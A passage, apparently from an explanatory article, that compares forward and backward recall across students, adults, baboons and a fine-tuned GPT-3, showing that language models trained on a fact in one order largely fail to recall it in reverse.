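|---|---|---|
| Students recalling word pairs | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Adults repeating digits | 5.30 digits | 4.54 digits |
| Baboons choosing between two shapes | At least 80% | 54.1% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on description-first facts | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The scores come from different tasks, and guessing would give the baboons 50%, so only the rough sizes of the gaps are comparable. People are usually a little slower or recall slightly less when going backward, but they can still do it even where the order of learning matters most, as in reciting the alphabet. Calderon and colleagues found that commercial models are also worse at recalling real facts in reverse but can still do it, though these models have probably trained on many of those facts in both orders.

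When the training text gives an invented fact in only one order, a next-token model shows a nearly total gap between recalling the fact in that order and recalling it in reverse. Berglund and colleagues knew of no ordering effect this stark in people.
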